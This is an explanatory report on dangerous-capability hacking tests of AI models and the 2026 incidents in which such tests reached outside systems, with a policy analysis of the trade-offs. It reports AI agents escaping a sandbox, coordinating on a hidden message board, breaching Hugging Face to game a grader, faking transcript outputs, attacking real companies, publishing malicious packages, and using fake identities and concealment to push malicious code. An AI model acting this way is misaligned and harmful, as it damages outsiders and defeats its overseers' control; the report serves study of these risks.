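# Weighing the value of dangerous-capability tests of AI models against the risk to outsiders

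## Why models are tested for dangerous abilities, and how a test can harm outsiders

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through work on a pathogen. AI developers run these tests, usually before release, and also give their models to external evaluators (firms, nonprofits and government institutes) for testing. In 2026, several tests of hacking ability reached the systems of outsiders, meaning people and organisations with no part in the test. A spillover is any unauthorised effect of a test on an outsider's machines, data or staff.

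CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Under this definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the danger depends on who uses the model. A state with its own hackers gains less from a competent hacking assistant than a small criminal group does. In a good test, the evaluators therefore specify the actor, the harmful outcome, the obstacle that the model removes and the obstacles that remain. Tests for misalignment instead check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Even a model that always does so can be dangerous if its user intends harm.

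In a hacking test, the model carries out the harmful act itself on a machine that stands in for a victim's, and the same commands may work on a real victim's machine if the model can reach one. Most biology tests do not carry this risk because the model only gives advice, and people would still have to obtain materials and act on the advice to cause harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to how many completed the practical steps.

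### What the results decide

Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model and which protections to add. OpenAI sorts its models by thresholds. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" threshold, but the later GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. It reports that, on a set of prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

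In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, according to KIRO 7's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment*.

Defenders act on the results too. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Alongside the announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to take services off the internet if they do not need to be there, deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. The test had made this advice more urgent, although Peter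 Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, conceded that none of it was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

### One run, from prompt to score

The simplest hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which evaluators borrowed from competitions among human hackers. The model must find the flag, a string of characters hidden on a target machine. Ghanem (2025) describes the set-up in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods. The model works from a small simulated computer, which testers link to another that has a deliberate weakness and holds the flag.

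A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and it begins with a prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company, which develops the Claude models, gave the model a fictional scenario, such as a job at a made-up company. The prompt contained instructions to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a secret from it, but did not specify how.

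The model then issues a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. Between steps, the software sends a standard message telling the model to carry on as it judges best. A human tester can send a hint instead, to see how close a stuck model is to a solution. The run ends when the model submits a flag or runs out of its time or computing allowance. A program compares the submission with the real flag, and only a match counts as a success.

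Pass-or-fail marking is practical for thousands of runs, but it hides partial progress. AISI therefore also divides tasks into checkpoints and uses software to review how far each attempt got, as Ghanem explains. Testers repeat the runs and report a success rate. For example, Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" category.

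This way of scoring matters for outsiders because a match proves that the model obtained the flag, but not where it did so. A test should therefore also have a scope, which sets out the targets and actions it authorises. Anthropic acknowledges that, in the exercises that went wrong, its prompt did not limit where Claude could look.

### What a cyber range adds

Capture-the-flag exercises leave out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. According to Ghanem, a typical exercise has a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another. Company networks also have Windows machines, internal barriers, dead ends and staff who watch for intruders. A cyber range, a simulated network that testers build for models to attack, can include all of these. Testers can then check not only whether the model found a string, but also things such as whether it got data out or set off an alarm.

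One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first survey to full takeover and would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model averaged 16 steps.

The December test used a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers planted no route in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.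 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Even this range was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

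### Why testers remove safeguards and sometimes connect the internet

A public model has several layers of protection. Its training teaches it to refuse some requests. Cyber classifiers, which are separate filters, detect and block prohibited hacking activity, and developers monitor how customers use the product. Safeguards-off testing removes the filters and sometimes other protections. In its capture-the-flag incidents, Anthropic had removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the models' safety training. OpenAI (2026) disclosed after its own incident that it had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse.

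These tests aim to find the most a model can do. If a filter blocks an early command, the score reflects the filter more than the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can miss a great deal even without filters. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw it out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. To rule out misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at drawing out abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that access to models without safety training could give evaluators that advantage.

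But the same filters also protect outsiders. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in its incidents. Once testers remove the filters, outsiders' safety depends much more on the sandbox, which *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) describes as a confined environment that keeps a model separate from the rest of the world.

Some testers deliberately connect the sandbox to the internet. AISI did so in a July 2026 test because a capable human attacker would have internet access and because the models needed to download tools, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). But most of Anthropic's test environments have no connection, OpenAI's allowed models only to install software packages through an internal server, and AISI itself ran Zero Energy without internet access.

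### Three routes to an outsider

In a sandbox escape, the model breaks out of the isolated environment where it is being tested. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026 because third-party software in the environment had a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Escapes are hard to guard against because testers must build the isolation before they know how capable the model is.

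A model needs no such skill when a connection is left open by mistake. Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed that the test machines were online. Claude had been told in the prompt that it had no connection, so for most of each run it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first reported three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth, from January 2026. Checking the connections before testing could have prevented these incidents.

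A model can also misuse access that testers gave it on purpose. This happened in AISI's July test, where models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI states that no model escaped. The weakness was in the test's scope and supervision. AISI had not told the models to avoid targeting real people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though an open-source maintainer had to catch and refuse malicious code.

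The routes can overlap. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University pointed out to Gold that OpenAI's sandbox was never completely cut off from a network, so the escape began from a narrow connection the testers had allowed. Distinguishing the routes is still useful for choosing precautions. Better isolation does little if a tester then gives the model an open connection, and a written scope may not restrain a model that is already ignoring its limits. Zero Energy's configuration error gave the models a head start, but the internet was off, so they could not reach outsiders from the range.

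### Who gains and who bears the loss

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. The idea goes back to Alfred Pigou, who observed in 1920 that private dealings can harm others without compensating them, so prices do not reflect the full cost to society. Pigou's remedy, as Condon recounts in *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, was a tax equal to the cost imposed on others. The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the term to AI testing after the Hugging Face breach. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Foley Hoag, quotes him as writing that it is "a classic externality" when a laboratory's test imposes costs on others.

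Suppose live monitoring would add $20,000 to the price of a test and reduce the expected damage to outsiders by $100,000. Society as a whole would gain from the monitoring, but a tester who never pays for the damage saves $20,000 by skipping it. Real testers do suffer some harm from an accident, through lost reputation and delays. OpenAI, for example, accepted slower research while it repaired its systems. But these losses may not match the outsider's.

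Two features make the problem harder than Pigou's. First, an outsider may never learn of the harm, in which case it cannot claim compensation. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. Second, testing benefits others besides the tester. When a test prompts a public warning, every organisation can use it for free, including outsiders who might be harmed by the next test and were never asked to accept that risk. If testers are charged for damage but not rewarded for useful warnings, they could therefore run fewer tests than the public would want.

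The policy question is how far to restrict dangerous-capability tests that could reach outsiders, and who should pay when one does. There are three main positions:

- Testers should keep running realistic tests with safeguards off, under better containment and monitoring, because, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP's *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), society needs to know in advance what models will be able to do.
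- Testers should seal their tests off from the internet, as the computer scientist Gang Wang proposed to AFP, and should not run those that they cannot seal.
- Testers should remain largely free to choose their methods but should pay for the harm they cause to outsiders, so that they have a reason of their own to take care.

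## Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

In each of the 2026 tests that reached outside systems, the testers had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. The incidents differ in how the models reached outsiders, how long it took anyone to notice, and who noticed first.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI gave each task to an agent, a copy of the model that works on its own with software tools. Each agent had its own sandbox, connected to an internal server from which the agent could install software packages. The server ran a program called Artifactory and fetched packages from the internet so that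 the agents did not have to.

The agents eventually got out through this server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there had been signs of trouble with it since May:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that depended on files it could not reach offline. It tried to get internet access through the package server and failed.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.
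- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server. Around this time, an internal team noticed activity on the message board and some of the unauthorised internet access.
- On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrative control of the server.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
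- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. Investigators discovered the next day that agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI took it offline.

OpenAI blocked the flaw, set up a new server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same software and soon built a new message board. The research model had been in training while the earlier board was active, and OpenAI thinks the training had rewarded this kind of improvised cooperation.

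The earliest signs came from training runs rather than dangerous-capability tests, so precautions that covered only the tests would have missed them. Outsiders were also involved before July. In May, agents in other research runs used Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally left public, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the later breach.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed user credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to enter its production infrastructure, which runs its live service. They ran commands on 41 of the worker systems that serve datasets, gained full control of at least one server, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Agents also copied some private data into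 public datasets. One altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.

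Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, an alert about a separate incident led OpenAI to the answer. Agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this break-in played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents reached the internet and nine since they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The delay might have been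 longer if the agents had not broken into OpenAI's infrastructure, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, which might have led them to OpenAI.

### The assessment by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

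Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. The group was organised, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments and some agents ruining their own chances of passing to gather information for the others.

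METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how ExploitGym marks its answers. OpenAI's initial disclosure had described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a checker that would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They looked to Hugging Face's systems for clues about how to fool this checker.

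OpenAI was not using such a checker, so an agent could have scored full marks by submitting a flag it had generated. The agents therefore broke into another company's systems to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running. If METR is right about the motive, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the reason for the attack.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs, although all those that METR found were small and obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents were trying to mislead the automated marking and seldom tried to deceive people. One of the most serious exceptions was a malicious code change that an agent had submitted with a misleading description.

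Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have ended the runs in response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI set the assessment's review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The account of the warning signs in May and of the decision on 27 June therefore relies solely on OpenAI's own statements. The assessment also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded.

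METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it drafted and edited the report. Because the transcripts were so long, the team had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read much of them. The model made several errors that the team took some time to catch, so the counts are best read as estimates.

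### The tests built by Irregular

In seven runs of Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, four Claude models reached outsiders through the unintended internet connection. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table draws on Anthropic's July and September accounts.

| Claude model | What went wrong in the exercise | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version (one run) | The model accidentally disabled its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | It gained administrative control of an outsider's machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its computing allowance |
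| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | The runs extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of user data; one run deleted a user account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | The model treated a real public software registry as part of the exercise | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's live database | The session timed out |
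| Internal research model (one run) | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had finished | It broke into a company's application and cloud accounts | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic considered the effects of the Opus 4.7 runs the most serious. The damage from Mythos 5 could have spread much further, because anyone could have installed the software from PyPI, the registry where most Python programmers get their packages. PyPI's security systems removed the software within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 affected systems belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to check them for malware.

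None of these incidents was discovered while it was happening. Anthropic began looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. According to its report at the time, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, had found three incidents by 24 July, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest of the three dated from April. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

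Other developers have disclosed incidents that came from the same exercise as the Opus 4.7 incident, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular had made up the company's name and normally checks that such names are not in use, but this time it overlooked a little-known website. The instructions gave internal addresses for the simulated target, and most runs kept to those addresses. In a handful of cases, models from several of Irregular's customers targeted the real site.

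OpenAI was one of these customers. Irregular informed it on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 4 August. OpenAI's model had broken into the real website through a basic weakness, then operated the site with credentials it had found. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Adding up the developers' announcements counts the same outsider more than once. The repeated incidents made matters worse for that outsider. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. The other three Claude incidents came from different exercises that also had an unintended internet connection.

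### How the Claude models responded to signs that their targets were real

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given wrong information about where they were. The newest of the three models then known to be involved, the internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

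By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation and attributed the incidents to two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts many times, altered the evidence shown to the models and recorded what the models did next.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company had agreed to take part because the site was reachable and had the right name. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established made almost no difference. When the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition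 from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The error therefore seems to have been assuming permission, which Opus 4.7 almost never questioned unless prompted.

Mythos 5 maintained that the internet it had reached was a simulation. It initially wrote that publishing its package on the real registry would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but later convinced itself that the registry was fake. The evidence that the systems were real was not especially hard to interpret. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its steps.

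Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

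The research model took more care. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Later it saw a real company's name and withdrew. That withdrawal had encouraged Anthropic in July, but when researchers replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic does not know whether it would have continued indefinitely or eventually stopped, as it might have if each step gave it a fresh chance to reconsider. Either way, one fortunate outcome had made the model look safer than it was.

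The replays are imperfect evidence. They start partway through a run, so the model inherits its earlier actions, and in longer replays another AI model invents the outside systems' responses. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, and the evidence against the July account comes from those comparisons. Irregular maintains that the shared exercise shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about the models' abilities, but it does not explain why they chose to attack the site.

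### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The institute was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could do with the internet access AISI had given them.

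AISI later identified 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the volunteers who maintain the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and harmful files to real people, and planted instructions for other AI coding tools to follow.

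The agents in this test were supposed to work independently, but one left public messages for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two unauthorised actions, both in one run. It picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left public and registered accounts with outside services. It also put a server containing attack code on the public internet, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

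AISI discovered this on the morning of 28 July, when its security team's general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The activity had lasted three days at most.

AISI found no resulting harm, but outsiders still had to deal with the agent. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. It is also unsure when the main agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

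### Later reviews and disclosures

METR agreed in September to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, with more freedom than it had at OpenAI. It can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information, and its initial eight weeks can be extended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered how far AI is speeding up the company's research and was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AISI also intends to have METR review its case, and was still settling the scope when it disclosed the incident.

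Some other episodes from 2026 look similar but may not have involved dangerous-capability tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that Anthropic later revealed that a Claude model had sent police a false tip about a murder and that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. These cases suggest that agents can affect outsiders during other kinds of work too, but neither account links the behaviour to a dangerous-capability test, so they are weak evidence about the risks of testing for hacking ability.

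### Causes that the incidents share

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as set. No model has produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in any of OpenAI's attempts. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board. Two of the Claude models had lost their targets before they turned to outside systems, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times.

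One of Anthropic's experiments suggests this last detail matters. Researchers replayed the moment when the research model found its target had gone, but this time told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time. However, impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to think there was no solution within the rules, but AISI also saw unauthorised actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

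Only Irregular's tests involved false statements about the environment. Their prompts said there was no internet connection when there was one, whereas AISI's agents knew they had internet access. Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently in Irregular's tests if they had known about the connection. But the false statement doesn't excuse everything that followed, since Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and attacked it anyway.

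Unclear scope was a more common problem, affecting both Anthropic's exercises and AISI's test. In ExploitGym, however, each agent had clear instructions to use one specific flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. METR found that agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Even a model that accepts a limit may not keep to it for long. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before a harmful step, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

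None of the testers had monitoring that could recognise and stop an out-of-scope action as it happened. Such monitoring is hard to build for hacking tests because the permitted behaviour already looks like an attack. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in its exercises, and that the real intrusions usually came hundreds of turns into a run. At OpenAI, the alert on 27 June led staff to the right test, but they let it continue, so better detection would not have been enough there.

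## The case for realistic tests with safeguards off

Less than four months after its own incident, AISI was again testing models with their cyber classifiers off, this time without internet access. Supporters of such tests think the 2026 incidents justify better precautions but not weaker tests. Andrew Lohn says in TAG24's *OpenAI model goes rogue during test* that it is important to test "with lower guardrails so that we know ahead of time" what models will be able to do. He also wants strict containment, with testers treating their environments like laboratories that hold dangerous viruses.

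The argument has four steps:

1. Attackers use the internet, and they remove a model's safeguards or find ways around them.
2. A test without those advantages can miss an ability that attackers will later find.
3. A developer that does not know about the ability releases the model with too little protection.
4. The public then suffers more harm than the test could have caused.

### What attackers have

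Safeguards on public models slow attackers down but do not reliably stop them. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards are improving. The testers took minutes to find a general method of getting around the rules of one generation of models, and several hours with the next.

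Attackers can also avoid the developer's filters by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. A safeguards-off test of a closed model is therefore a forecast of the hacking ability attackers will have within about a year, even if the closed model's own safeguards hold.

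Supporters give a similar reason for internet access. Irregular says that without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity", because real attackers rely on the internet. But the company calls controlled access critical only "at times". AISI was already restricting network access in all its other evaluations when its July test went wrong. Neither Irregular nor AISI quantifies how much fidelity a test loses when it runs offline.

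### How a test can miss an ability

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call a missed ability a false negative. An evaluator who can turn off the classifiers, or use a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, can better tell a model that won't do something from one that can't.

Even with safeguards off, a test can miss a dangerous capability if evaluators have too little time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Irregular says developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours.

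Testing the wrong version of a model can also mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Commentators who relied on the early results concluded that the model was nothing special.

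A false negative matters because developers match their protections to the abilities they know about. After GPT-6 Astra's strong early results, for example, OpenAI set the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. If the tests had missed Astra's abilities, OpenAI would have had less reason to do this. This step of the argument is plausible, but a documented case of a developer releasing a model too freely because a test missed an ability would strengthen it. The confusion over Mythos Preview comes close, but it misled outside commentators, and there is no sign that it affected Anthropic's decisions.

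### What AISI found in April and May

AISI's published results are the best evidence that safeguards-off tests produce useful knowledge. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises and two cyber ranges. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines.

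The model failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. It was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded from this only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone had already given it access. The ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

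By May, Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, which left the institute without a good way to measure them.

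### The December result

AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The simulated company kept its corporate, management and research systems separate and followed many recommended security practices. AISI told the models their objective but gave them no hints.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen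 in its earlier ranges. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than these results show.

The range was easier to attack than a real network in some ways besides the missing security team and the configuration error. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

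But according to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh pointed out that the network of Zero Energy, the simulated company, may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

Zero Energy supports the case for turning safeguards off in realistic tests, but not for giving the models internet access. AISI got its most alarming result offline, while it separately monitored the models to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Supporters of internet access could answer that the models started inside the network, whereas a real attacker must first get in and might need the internet to do so. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version, according to Mathur.

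### What the results changed

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, and AISI says its results support that rating. The company released the model with stricter safeguards and requires an additional security review for broader access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Governments have used the results too. AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publishing them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he drew on AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing when he called for an international agreement on human control of AI. The NCSC told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

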